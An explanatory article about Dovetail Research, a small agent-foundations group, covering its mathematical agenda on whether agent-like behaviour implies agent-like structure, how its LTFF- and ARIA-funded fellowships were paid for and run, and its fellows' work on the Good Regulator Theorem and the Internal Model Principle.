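# Dovetail Research and its agent foundations fellowships: aims, funding and results

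## What is Dovetail, and what is it trying to prove?

Dovetail is a small research group that tries to prove theorems about agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting on the world. Alex Altair founded it and leads it with Alfred Harwood. Its field, agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they work, mostly without experiments on AI models. The group's central question is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the inner workings of one. Its motive is AI safety, and *Our research agenda* gives its mission as helping humanity get safely through the creation of powerful AI systems.

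The group grew out of a project that Altair led in the first quarter of 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, lists his six teammates: Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Mateusz Bagiński, Amaury Lorin and Harwood. They worked a few hours a week on preliminary questions, such as what "structure" could mean mathematically and what it takes for one thing to be a model of another, and ran out of time before they found a theorem. In his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair describes the camp as an experiment in whether he should lead other researchers, and the fellowship that followed as a second round, this time with pay. He advertised that fellowship, in *Work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship*, as an independent researcher with a grant from the Long-Term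 Future Fund, and later added the name Dovetail to the advertisement. By the time of *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Harwood was leading the group with him and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was paying for new members.

Dovetail's public account of its aims is largely Altair's own. He explains in *About this wiki* that he wrote all of the group's wiki when it was created. He uses "we" there for ideas he wants to be the background culture of the research, and adds that other members will have their own beliefs and priorities.

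### Behaviour and structure

Dovetail uses "behaviour" to mean a system's actions as a function of its observations, which is a set of input-output pairs. "Structure" means the mechanism that produces those pairs. In Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure*, Altair gives examples of the same behaviour coming from different structures. The expressions x + x and 2x give the same number for every x by different operations, and sorting algorithms such as quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it, so even a complete record of a system's behaviour is not enough to identify its program.

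Dovetail cares about structure because, in practice, nobody sees how a system responds to every input. The system's structure determines how it will respond to the untested ones, including any on which it would do harm.

Agent-like behaviour means reliably steering many different environments towards particular outcomes. Altair's working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three parts. A world model starts with no information about which world it is in and updates as observations arrive. A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their results. A representation of values then selects the preferred result. The later version in Dovetail's *Agent* adds input and output channels and a boundary between the agent and its environment.

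The same page has an informal argument that the behaviour requires a world model. Suppose a policy has to warm a room by pressing one of two buttons. In half of the rooms the left button heats and the right one cools, and in the other half they are reversed. No fixed sequence of presses works in both kinds of room, so a policy that succeeds everywhere must be using its observations to tell the rooms apart. This correctly shows that information about the environment must get into the policy, but it leaves open what form the information takes. The rule "switch buttons whenever the last press made the room colder" succeeds in every room with one bit of memory, and it is a stretch to call that bit a model of the world.

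### Where the problem came from

The agent structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces it, within the field, to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. It attracted wider interest after John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) set out what a solution would have to look like.

Wentworth was responding to a $5,000 prize that Thomas Kwa had offered for a precise statement and proof of a particular selection theorem. A selection theorem is a proof that anything that passes a given performance test must have a given property. The goal was to prove that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth later added the condition that the system must steer robustly.

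Wentworth attached strict conditions. By "search" he meant a distinct part of the system that takes in a goal, returns a plan, and exchanges nothing else with the other parts except random noise. The world model must also be a separable part with its own interface. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts does not count. He also set a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof needs only one realistic mathematical framework, but a disproof has to carry over to every framework that plausibly fits the real world. He expected people to cite Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no general procedure can decide interesting facts about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. He found this unconvincing because neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs.

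Alex Flint raised a serious objection to the demand for separable parts in the comments on Wentworth's post. He described an agent that keeps a current plan and improves it in rounds. In each round, it samples a batch of candidate world models, scores each against the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan a little for every model, giving more weight to those that score better. Flint argued that the plan converges on the one an agent would reach by modelling first and planning second. Yet the computer's memory never holds a world model that represents the agent's overall beliefs. Flint conceded that this method takes more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

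Dovetail responds by treating agent structure as a matter of degree. Altair acknowledges on the wiki that an agent's world model may be mixed up with its planning, and wants definitions under which such a system still counts as partly agent-structured. Nobody can tell whether this answers Flint until someone supplies those definitions.

### Altair's loose formalism

Altair's April 2024 post recasts the question as the outline of a theorem. It begins with two coupled systems, a policy and an environment. The policy is anything that takes in observations and puts out actions, whether or not it is an agent. The environment receives those actions and returns observations. Time runs in steps, and for simplicity each observation and action is a single bit.

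The environment has a state s, and the policy has a state m, which serves as its memory. At each step, the environment emits an observation, obs(s). The policy updates its memory to m′, which depends on m and obs(s), and outputs an action, act(m′). The environment then moves to a new state that depends on s and act(m′). The policy receives only the observation, not s itself. Scoring uses the sequence of environment states, because that is where steering would show up.

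Altair then takes a class of environments and a class of policies, and runs every policy in every environment. A function perf(π, t) gives each policy π a single score for how well it has done by time t across all the environments. Altair first filters out every policy that scores below some threshold r, then every policy whose description is longer than n.

What remains is a set of short policies that perform well, and the hope is to show that these must be agents to some degree. For this Altair posits a function struct(π) between 0 and 1, where an ideal agent has the value 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. The theorem he would like has the form

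struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for every surviving policy. Here δ is the policy's shortfall from ideal performance. He uses the shortfall because only finitely many action sequences are possible by time t (2 to the power t), so a threshold that kept rising would eventually eliminate everything. The length limit needs a floor for a similar reason: if n is smaller than the length of an actual agent, no good policy fits under it.

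Such a formula would give the minimum amount of agent structure that a machine-learning model must contain, given its size, how long it ran and how well it did. The inequality is trivial if ε is always 1, but interesting if ε shrinks towards 0 as the running time grows and the shortfall vanishes. (The post writes this limit with δ going to infinity, which can't be what was intended if δ is a shortfall.) Altair allows that the truth may be weaker. The bound might tighten only along some routes to the limit, or a whole family of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure.

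Altair says explicitly that this is not yet a conjecture. A conjecture is a mathematical statement with a truth value, and this one's main terms are undefined. He specifies the input and output types of perf and struct, but not the functions themselves or the two classes. Even expected utility, the most natural choice for perf, requires a utility function over environment states and a probability for each environment. Struct is surely the hardest term to define. A definition that implicitly refers to performance would make the theorem trivially true, while one modelled too closely on a textbook agent would make it false for uninteresting reasons.

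The setting also treats the policy and environment as separate systems connected by two channels, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Altair made that simplification deliberately, to have some chance of progress.

### Lookup tables and mazes

The standard counterexample is the lookup table, a policy that lists an action for each input and computes nothing. For any policy that does well over a finite time, some lookup table behaves identically and gets the same score, but has no agent structure, so a theorem that assumes only good performance can't guarantee agent structure.

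The length limit exists to rule out such tables. For example, a table for the parity of 20 bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise, needs a row for each of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible inputs. A program needs only a few lines to start at 0, read the bits one at a time, flip the value at every 1, and output the result. With 21 bits, the table doubles to 2,097,152 rows, while only one number in the program changes. Harwood (2025) points out in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that a table still grows with its number of entries even under a maximally efficient entropy code, which gives common entries shorter labels. Exactly half of the outputs in the parity table are ones, so such a code saves nothing, and the outputs of the 20-bit table alone take up 128 kilobytes.

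For three bits, though, the table has eight rows and is about as short as the program. The filter rules out tables only when the number of possible histories is large, which is why Altair's formula includes running time. The policy that survives in this example is a parity calculator, which is clearly not an agent, so capping length removes tables but doesn't ensure that the remaining policies are agents. Flint's tangled planner would probably pass too, since it is a short loop that runs slowly, and Altair's filter limits a program's length but not its computing time.

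The class of environments has to rule out the non-agent policies that the length limit allows. Altair gives the example of a class containing only mazes without loops, where a policy passes if it ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" solves all of them without a map, prediction or plan, and it is short enough to meet the length limit. The rule can fail if the class also includes mazes with loops, because a walker following the outer wall may return to the start without reaching a goal in the interior. Altair notes that a wider class of environments also provides a second way to rule out lookup tables, since a finite table has no row for a situation outside its list, whereas an agent may cope with it.

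The class of environments can also be too wide. Wentworth compares a disproof that allows arbitrary environments to a proof that learning is impossible because some very general class of functions takes exponentially many examples to learn. The real world has regularities that make learning possible, and a useful theorem has to assume some of them. Part of the problem is choosing a class varied enough that wall-following fails but regular enough that modelling helps.

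### What an answer would be good for

Dovetail describes its programme as a pair of bets. The first is that researchers can turn many of the currently conceptual arguments for extinction risk from AI into mathematical theorems, which the group thinks would give developers more precise guidance and lend weight to regulation. The second, about designing safe systems, is that a system's safety depends largely on general structural properties, such as how strongly it optimises or how close it is to an ideal agent. Dovetail is also betting that mathematics is an efficient way to understand these properties and that the conclusions will apply to the systems people actually build. It distinguishes this work from formal verification of software, which it does not pursue.

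The agent structure problem is relevant to both bets. If behaviour implies structure, developers could use a model's performance in training to bound how agentic it is, without examining its internals. Altair also thinks a good theorem would settle what the word "agent" should mean, much as Claude Shannon persuaded people to adopt his measure of information by deriving it from a few intuitive axioms.

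Altair calls a disproof equally exciting. It would mean that some systems perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents inside. Dovetail infers that such systems would be less dangerous, so society could build them with more confidence. A disproof alone would not show this. Dovetail's *Agents are dangerous* attributes much of the danger to general-purpose search, which lets an agent optimise anything its world model covers. But a system that reliably steers many environments towards a bad outcome is dangerous however it works inside. A disproof would be reassuring only if it came with an account of what the non-agents do outside the tested environments. It would also have to meet Wentworth's standard, since a counterexample in one formalism may show only that the formalism was poorly chosen.

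### Too far from real systems, or too slow?

The most common complaint about agent foundations is that it has little connection to the AI systems it is meant to make safe. In Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety*, Altair partly agrees. He says it is very hard to see how papers in abstract mathematics would change the code that programmers at OpenAI write, and he does not expect the field to produce numbers that engineers can plug in.

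He replies that theory helps in other ways. The equation E = mc² showed that matter could in principle release enormous energy, long before anyone knew how to extract it. Chaos theory and observations of the atmosphere give a strong reason not to attempt a weather forecast a month ahead. Software engineers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of its input size, and they don't need to calculate the exact number of steps to do so. Altair expects mostly results of this last, qualitative kind, for example that the probability of some type of outcome falls off exponentially under reasonable assumptions.

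These are fair examples of theory guiding practice, but chaos theory became a reason to give up on monthly forecasts only once meteorologists had established that the weather is a chaotic system. To guide practice, a theorem about agents would likewise need evidence that trained models satisfy its assumptions, which the wiki leaves to later work.

Altair (2025) explains in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* why he runs no experiments for now. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, so the work is not pure mathematics. But he wrote in August 2025 that powerful agents did not yet exist, that existing models did not display what he was trying to understand, and that researchers lacked understanding more than data. He models his approach on the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before they had built computers.

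One anonymous commenter objected to Altair's argument, saying that humans and current AI models are both partly agentic and can be studied. The commenter added that for every mathematical model that captures a complex system, a great many similar-looking ones do not, and researchers can tell them apart only by checking them against evidence. Two others disputed his history, saying that Alan Turing's 1936 paper tackled a problem in pure logic and was not an attempt to build better computers. Altair admitted that he was not very confident of his version. Bagiński, from the original camp team, found the essay clarifying but thought it an open question whether a theory of agents will resemble the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, where researchers often have to simulate and observe.

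Dovetail acknowledges that its problems have no well-defined success criteria, because the field has no agreed concepts or methods. It aims to find definitions that researchers come to accept as capturing the relevant properties of AI systems, and then methods that work. Altair says his daily work consists of reading mathematics, trying to state and prove theorems, searching for earlier papers, checking his thinking with other researchers, and worrying about whether his assumptions match reality. For now, a small community has to judge whether the definitions are the right ones, although anyone competent can check the proofs. Altair told his critics that he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and that he would look for concrete applications once he did.

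Altair had been working on this for a little over three years by then, and said he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Dovetail has no real rebuttal to the criticism that its work is slow, and Altair had partly conceded the point earlier. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he wrote that one more person would do more good by slowing down AI than by joining his field. He stayed because he was best at theory, and hoped that other people would handle policy.

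## How were the fellowships funded and run, and what did Altair learn?

Dovetail has publicly acknowledged two grants that paid its fellows. The first, $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, covered the four fellows of 2024–2025. The second, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs speculative research, paid for the cohorts recruited in 2025 and 2026. Most public information about the first grant comes from Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, which he posted in early 2025 while the fellowship was still running. The report is frank, but Altair was assessing his own management of the programme and its money.

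### Recruiting the first cohort

Altair advertised in September 2024 for someone to work remotely for about 20 hours a week over three months. He offered $25 an hour, which he thought comparable to a graduate student's pay. Part-time hours saved money, and he also believed that work on a big abstract problem yields less after about 20 hours a week.

Applicants had a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview about possible projects. Altair next paid them $200 to spend four to eight hours writing a proposal, and went through it with them in a final hour-long interview.

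Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and Harwood, who had kept working with him part-time since AI Safety Camp, joined automatically as the fourth fellow. Altair turned some applicants down because their mathematics was too weak or their interests too far from his, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. He noticed that some applicants already belonged to the agent foundations community around LessWrong, the online forum where Dovetail posts its work, while the rest seemed to be applying to anything connected with AI. He suspected that this second group had seen the advertisement in large Slack workspaces.

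The group was young. According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, Harwood had a PhD in physics from University College London, but Dalcy Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard, José Pedro Faustino was an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo, and Daniel C was a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Altair had dropped out of college twice and was teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum.

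The five of them met weekly and talked on a Discord server, to which Altair also invited some outside researchers. Fellows started their own reading groups, which he hadn't planned but found very useful. After three months he extended the fellowship. He gives the length as four months in one place and three in another, perhaps because he was counting from different dates.

### Where the $60,000 went

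By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000. At $25 an hour that is 960 hours of research, which he rounds to 1,000. He had also spent $2,600 on the Dovetail website, $800 on two graphic designers, $240 on copy-editing posts, and $200 on running some talks and editing the videos.

These items total $27,840. A little over $32,000 remained because the fellows had worked fewer hours than Altair had planned for. He expected the extension to bring total spending to about $60,000. If he spent the whole remainder on wages, it would pay for nearly 1,300 hours, about a third more than the fellows had worked so far.

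Altair reports no salary for himself and explains that it is hard to give a clear figure. The LTFF had allowed him to keep the entire grant as his own pay, so in effect he paid the fellows with money he could have kept. The grant went into his personal bank account, and he declared it to the US tax authorities as income. Between applying for the grant and receiving it, he had also paid one future fellow with his own money. He regards that payment as part of the grant too, though he leaves it out of the $24,000.

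Altair tried to hire contractors to write out two proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He had chosen the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem, which both concern when a controller must contain a model of what it controls. Plenty of people were interested, but he soon concluded that the work would cost far more than it was worth and dropped the plan. He still wanted the proofs, and invited anyone who could write them at a reasonable price to persuade him.

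### Why there were no papers

Altair said the group had nothing to publish because it had no results yet. He thought a more skilled writer could have turned its material into papers, but that these would mostly have wasted readers' time. But he also thought it was mostly a mistake for AI safety researchers around LessWrong to publish so rarely in academic venues.

By "no results", Altair presumably meant that the group had nothing substantial enough for a paper. The same retrospective lists two posts under the heading "Results", and he describes them as original but small. He applied the same high standard to himself: "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

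Part of his explanation is that the fellows spent most of the first three months getting up to speed on AI safety and agent foundations, as the camp team had. The 960 hours, split among four people, came to 240 each, or six weeks of full-time work. Few doctoral students would have a paper after six weeks in a new field, so the lack of one is weak evidence about the fellows' ability.

Altair also blames the subject. AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS, another AI safety fellowship, do produce papers from projects of similar length. He thinks that in most of these projects the team forms a hypothesis, trains a small model, runs an experiment and analyses the results, all within three months. This often makes a coherent paper even when the results are unexpected, whereas a failed attempt at a proof usually leaves much less to write about. Other projects are led by someone with an established research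 programme, such as a professor with a laboratory, who can easily hand out smaller pieces of it.

Theoretical work may be slower on average, but Altair says he can think of people who have produced the kind of results he wants within three months. He accepts that his own skill is at least partly responsible for how the fellowships turned out.

His evidence about that skill is mixed. He could hold his own in technical conversations and kept being invited to conferences and workshops, but he could not keep up with the fellows' four technical projects, even though he had assigned some of the work himself. He called his funding a very strong signal but did not treat it as proof of competence, since he had seen other people repeatedly win grants and attract collaborators while, in his opinion, making poor use of both.

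Altair's most useful regret was having the fellows work on four separate projects, because he could do something about that. He had let them work on whatever interested them most, so they collaborated less and he was less help to each of them. He thought some would have been equally happy with a different project, so he could have arranged for more of them to work together. He also wished he had asked everyone to present their project to the others a few weeks in, because the weekly meetings were mostly check-ins, too brief for anyone to follow the technical work. Dovetail had paid for about 1,000 hours of research, but these were split across four projects of about 240 hours each, and the fellows spent much of that time learning the background.

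Four of the eight full posts that Altair lists are explainers, which make an existing result understandable without adding a new one. He encourages them because he thinks most research is badly explained, and because newcomers who write one learn where their understanding stops. He concedes that a good explainer takes a long time to write and arguably means fewer new results, but the fellows would have spent some of that time anyway, since they had to read and understand the papers. Altair was also open to the argument that aiming harder for papers would produce more results, not just more papers.

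Limited time and divided effort are enough to explain why the fellows had no papers by early 2025, but they don't fully explain Altair's own limited progress over three years, since he didn't have to learn his agenda from scratch. Either the problems are very hard or he was not yet good enough to solve them, and he couldn't tell which from one small fellowship. He concluded that he was a reasonably good fit for leading researchers, and he leaned slightly further towards doing that instead of the research itself.

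### The ARIA grant

Altair ended the retrospective hoping for enough money to hire people full-time for at least a year. A suitable source had already opened in January 2025, when ARIA invited proposals for small grants, called opportunity seeds, on how mathematics could help make powerful AI systems behave safely and as intended. ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) offered £10,000 to £500,000 for up to two years and asked for a proposal of no more than three pages. ARIA expected to fund about ten projects.

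ARIA's criteria suited a group with a long-term agenda and no papers. It wanted speculative ideas that would probably not go ahead without its support, and said it cared more about an applicant's idea and motivation than their CV. Its examples included mathematical theories of AI training and of AI systems' internal representations, which are close to Dovetail's work. By default, recipients must make everything they produce freely available.

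ARIA eventually funded 15 projects. In June 2026 ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* listed Dovetail among them as active, with Harwood as its lead. The other projects included Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research on AI alignment and work by the research group Timaeus on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. ARIA required most applicants to do more than half of their work in the UK, by both cost and staff time. This is probably why the grant is in Harwood's name, since Altair lives in the San Francisco Bay Area.

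ARIA does not give the size of each seed on that page, but one entry in its list of awards may be Dovetail's. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) includes a grant of £299,760 to an individual, for 12 months from 12 August 2025, under the same Mathematics for Safe AI heading. Dovetail was advertising ARIA-funded places by mid-September 2025, and it later required its 2026 fellows to finish by mid-August, when that grant would end. The evidence is circumstantial, because ARIA withholds the names of individual recipients and individuals also lead other projects on its list. If this grant is Dovetail's, it was several times larger than Dovetail's first.

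### Pay and terms in 2025 and 2026

The new money paid for two rounds of recruitment. Dovetail set out the terms in *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* and again in spring 2026. Both times it planned for roughly four to six people besides Altair and Harwood, working between half-time and full-time.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time pay, per year | £36,000 | £62,400 (£30 an hour) |
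| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks, ending by mid-August |
| Extension | Up to a year for some fellows | Only if funding allowed |
| Location | UK applicants preferred | UK residents only |
| Selection | Three interviews and a paid proposal | Two interviews and a paid proposal |
| Suggested projects | A sentence or two each | One-page problem statements |
| Expected at the end | A write-up | A write-up, and preferably a talk |

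On a 40-hour week, £36,000 a year is a little over £17 an hour, so the rate rose by almost three-quarters. A full-time fellow would have earned about £6,900 for ten weeks in 2025 and £12,000 in 2026. Dovetail (2026) gave no reason for the increase. Dovetail may have had to pay more to recruit quickly, within one country, for a job that might last only ten weeks.

Some of the changes follow from what Altair learned. A one-page problem statement gives a newcomer a precise mathematical question on the first day, whereas the first cohort had to develop projects from much looser suggestions. Dovetail also told applicants in 2026 that world models were a running theme of its research, which should make fellows' projects more likely to overlap. It still let them propose their own topics and work alone.

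The earlier problem remained in the cohort that began in November 2025. At least six people took part, and they described six different projects, although two of these were about world models. Unlike in the first cohort, two people were leading the group, so Altair no longer had to follow all the work alone.

The talks at the end of the fellowship are a weaker fix because they come too late to change how the group works. Altair had wanted fellows to present their work a few weeks in, so that they could follow one another's projects while there was still time to help. The final talks are still good practice for the speakers and may attract outside interest.

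Dovetail has also given inconsistent figures for how long newcomers need. Altair estimated six weeks in his 2024 advertisement, then raised this to about three months in the *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, but the 2025 and 2026 advertisements went back to six weeks. The figures may measure different things. In the later advertisements, six weeks is the time needed to get a sense of how the main concepts relate to the research problems, which requires less understanding than being ready to solve one.

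A ten-week fellowship leaves four weeks for research if the six-week figure is right, and none if the three-month figure is right. In 2025 Dovetail could make up for this by keeping some people for a year, and it described the ten weeks as an extended trial for a longer collaboration. The 2026 fellows had no assurance of a longer stay. Dovetail warned applicants in 2025 that results seem to take longer than ten weeks, but in 2026 it applied the warning only to "big results", which suggests that it had come to expect small ones sooner.

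The 2026 search also reached mathematicians outside the AI safety community. In April the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) ran a notice in its bulletin seeking people with strong mathematical research ability, with or without experience in AI safety. This is a sensible way to find people who can prove theorems, but it also brings in those with the most background to learn, and this cohort has less time for that than any other.

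### Dovetail's position since August 2026

Dovetail has grown from a very small group. When the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of research in the field, estimated its size at one to ten full-time staff, Altair replied that the average for 2024 was about two. The survey listed the group and ARIA judged a proposal for future work, but neither assessed what the fellowships achieved.

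Funding for Dovetail's next stage is uncertain. ARIA's lists of new awards for the first half of 2026 show no apparent second grant to the group. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March has no new award under Mathematics for Safe AI, and ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June has only one, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These lists omit awards below £25,000 and extensions worth less than half of the original grant, so Dovetail could have received a modest top-up without appearing in them.

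Dovetail also can't return to its first funder, the LTFF, which is closing down. EA Funds noted the closure when it launched a new Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million in seed money. The new fund accepts applications from individuals and from new and established organisations, and ARIA now takes proposals for opportunity seeds on a rolling basis. Dovetail could apply to either, and would now have the work of three cohorts to show.

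## What did the 2024–2025 fellows produce?

By 14 March 2025, when Altair published his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the first cohort (Harwood, Faustino, Ku and Daniel C) had produced four explainers, two small results and two opinion pieces. Ku had also written three short notes. Most of this work concerns whether a system that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

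Harwood wrote half of the full posts: the explainer *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, both results (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*) and the opinion piece *Abstractions are not Natural*. Faustino wrote *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*, Ku wrote two explainers of a paper on causal world models, and Daniel C wrote the other opinion piece, *Towards building blocks of ontologies*. Faustino's *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* and Harwood's explainer and critique of the same principle appear to date from the extension. Harwood posted the critique on 17 May 2025.

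### The Good Regulator Theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved that designing a controller requires making a model, a step engineers had long treated as optional. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it succeeds in keeping its owner alive.

Their theorem has three variables. The system S is random. The regulator R receives the value of S and responds with an action, possibly a random one. S and R together determine the outcome Z. A good regulator makes Z as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by its Shannon entropy:

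H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy is 0 bits if Z always takes the same value, and it rises as the probability spreads over more values.

Suppose S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Z is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. If R never changes, Z is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If R = −S, Z is always 0 and its entropy is 0. R = 1 − S is equally good, although Z is then always 1, because entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, not whether anyone wants them. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as good by this measure.

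The proof relies on the fact that shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. If the regulator plays R = −S, except that when S is 0 it chooses R = 0 or R = 1 with equal probability, then Z is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, and its entropy is 0.65 bits. Always choosing R = 0 when S is 0 moves the remaining 1/6 probability to Z = 0 and reduces the entropy to zero. The same improvement is possible whenever a regulator randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes, so no such regulator can be optimal.

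A regulator could still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby exclude this by requiring a good regulator to have no unnecessary complexity, meaning no needless randomness. The theorem is only that the remaining regulators take one definite action for each value of S, so R = f(S) for some function f.

Calling f a model is misleading because f need not preserve any information about S. If Z in the example is instead the remainder of S × R, a regulator stuck at R = 0 holds Z at 0 whatever S is. Since a constant is a valid function of S, this regulator meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, but observing it reveals nothing about S. In their abstract, they claim an isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one match, but they prove only that there is a mapping, which may merge any number of states. Harwood concludes that the result is a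 neat fact about random variables and entropy but has little bearing on models.

Harwood's explainer has one slip, the claim that changing the probabilities of S does not change the best regulator. In general it does. Suppose a regulator can steer the first of three states to outcome a or b, the second to a or c, and the third to b or c. No outcome is available from all three, so the best it can do is bring two states to a shared outcome and leave out the rarest one. Which state is rarest depends on the probabilities. Conant and Ashby correctly noted that the mapping changes as the statistics of S change.

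Richard Kennaway raised a different objection in the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Harwood's standard example was a thermostat, with the outside temperature as S. Kennaway pointed out that a real thermostat measures the room temperature, Z, and never measures S. He argued that the theorem therefore excludes every controller that senses the thing it controls. Harwood replied that one can unroll the loop in time, with a separate variable for the temperature at each step. Kennaway answered that time is continuous and that the unrolled diagram only disguises the loop.

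Conant and Ashby knew about such controllers and called control by error a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because the error has to occur before the controller can correct it. Kennaway's objection doesn't invalidate the proof, but it means that the theorem's main case excludes most everyday controllers.

The explainer was still useful. The original paper is hard to read, and the best earlier guide that Harwood found ran to 44 pages. One reader had followed the same sources and given up, hoping that someone would write such a post. LessWrong's curators featured the post, and one of them said it would be sad if much later work had cited the theorem for its title without checking the proof.

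### A regulator that can't see everything

Harwood's generalisation drops the assumption that the regulator receives S itself. The regulator instead receives an observation X, which may carry only part of the information about S. The outcome may also depend partly on chance, even when S and R are fixed.

In the first example, suppose the regulator learns only whether S is 0. If S is not 0, it is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and no action gives the same outcome for both. Suppose the regulator plays R = 0 in that case, so that Z is 1 or 2. When S is 0, which has probability 1/3, it can play R = 1 to make Z equal 1. Z is then 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its entropy is 0.918 bits, the lowest this regulator can achieve.

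Wentworth had already proved a version for imperfect knowledge in which the regulator maximises expected utility. He wasn't sure the result held for entropy, because entropy, unlike expected utility, can't be optimised separately for each observation. In the example, R = 1 is a good response to S = 0 only because of what the regulator does when S is not 0.

Harwood's proof avoids this by holding the rest of the policy fixed. Suppose that after some observation the regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The distribution of Z is then a mixture of the distributions that each action would produce if the regulator always took it. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than whichever of them has less. In the example, R = 1 and R = 2 are equally good responses to S = 0, but choosing between them with a coin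 toss makes Z equally likely to be 1 or 2 and raises the entropy from 0.918 bits to 1. A good regulator therefore randomises only between actions that give the same distribution of Z, and the ban on needless randomness rules that out too.

According to the second half of the theorem, a good regulator responds in the same way to any two observed values of X that imply the same probabilities for S. It therefore behaves as if it first calculated the probability of each state of S and then acted on that calculation alone.

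This was a modest advance, since Wentworth had already supplied the set-up and the form of the conclusion, and had noted that the original proof covers any X from which S can be fully reconstructed. Harwood added the proof for entropy when X leaves S uncertain, allowed for chance in the outcome, and removed Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. As far as he could tell, nobody had written this version down. When a reader asked for a practical example, Harwood called the set-up a toy model and said he had wanted to tie up a loose end in Wentworth's post.

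### The Internal Model Principle

The Internal Model Principle comes closer to what Kennaway wanted, because it deals with controllers that run over time and respond to errors. The fellows worked from an abstract version that the control theorist W. M. Wonham published in 1976. For example, a greenhouse controller might open the blinds at the right hour every day and receive a signal only when it gets the hour wrong. It receives no signal while it is on time, so it can stay on time only if it has its own 24-hour clock.

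As Harwood presents it in *The Internal Model Principle*, the theorem treats the environment and the controller as one joint system. The joint state x moves at each step to α(x), and γ(x) is the controller's part of the state. The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- **Regulation.** The joint system has entered a set of good states and never leaves it.
- **Feedback structure.** Within the good states, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, because there is no error to respond to.
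- **Detectability.** Any two different joint states in that set eventually lead to different controller states.

The controller therefore has its own update rule, β, with β(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)). Advancing the whole system and then reading off the controller's state gives the same result as reading off that state and advancing it alone. Each joint state in the set also corresponds to a different controller state, because if two joint states shared one, the feedback condition would give them the same controller states at every later step, violating detectability. The controller "models" the system in the sense that anyone who knows the controller's state can work out the joint state now and at every later step.

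Two examples in Faustino's *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* show why the theorem needs both of the last two conditions. In one, a robot walks to the right along the whole numbers, and the controller registers only whether its position is odd or even. The controller can alternate between "odd" and "even" by itself, so the feedback condition holds. But positions 0 and 2 produce the same sequence forever, so detectability fails, and the controller doesn't capture the robot's steady movement to the right. In the other, the system is an infinite string of binary digits that shifts one place at each step, and the controller registers the leading digit. Over time it receives every digit, so detectability holds, but the feedback condition fails because the present digit doesn't determine the next one.

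One of Harwood's readers complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, and said the substantive claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they do their job. He had defended detectability as a rule for labelling states, under which states that never make a difference to the controller count as one. But that rule reduces the walking robot's endless line to two positions, "odd" and "even", which the controller then models perfectly. In some systems, relabelling leaves a single state, so the match is trivial.

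Harwood also had to correct his claim that the controller is isomorphic to the environment. After a reader's questions, he acknowledged that two controller states can accompany the same environment state, so the one-to-one match is with joint states. As for whether the principle works as a selection theorem or implies anything about world models in agents, he thought the answer was somewhere between "sort of" and "no".

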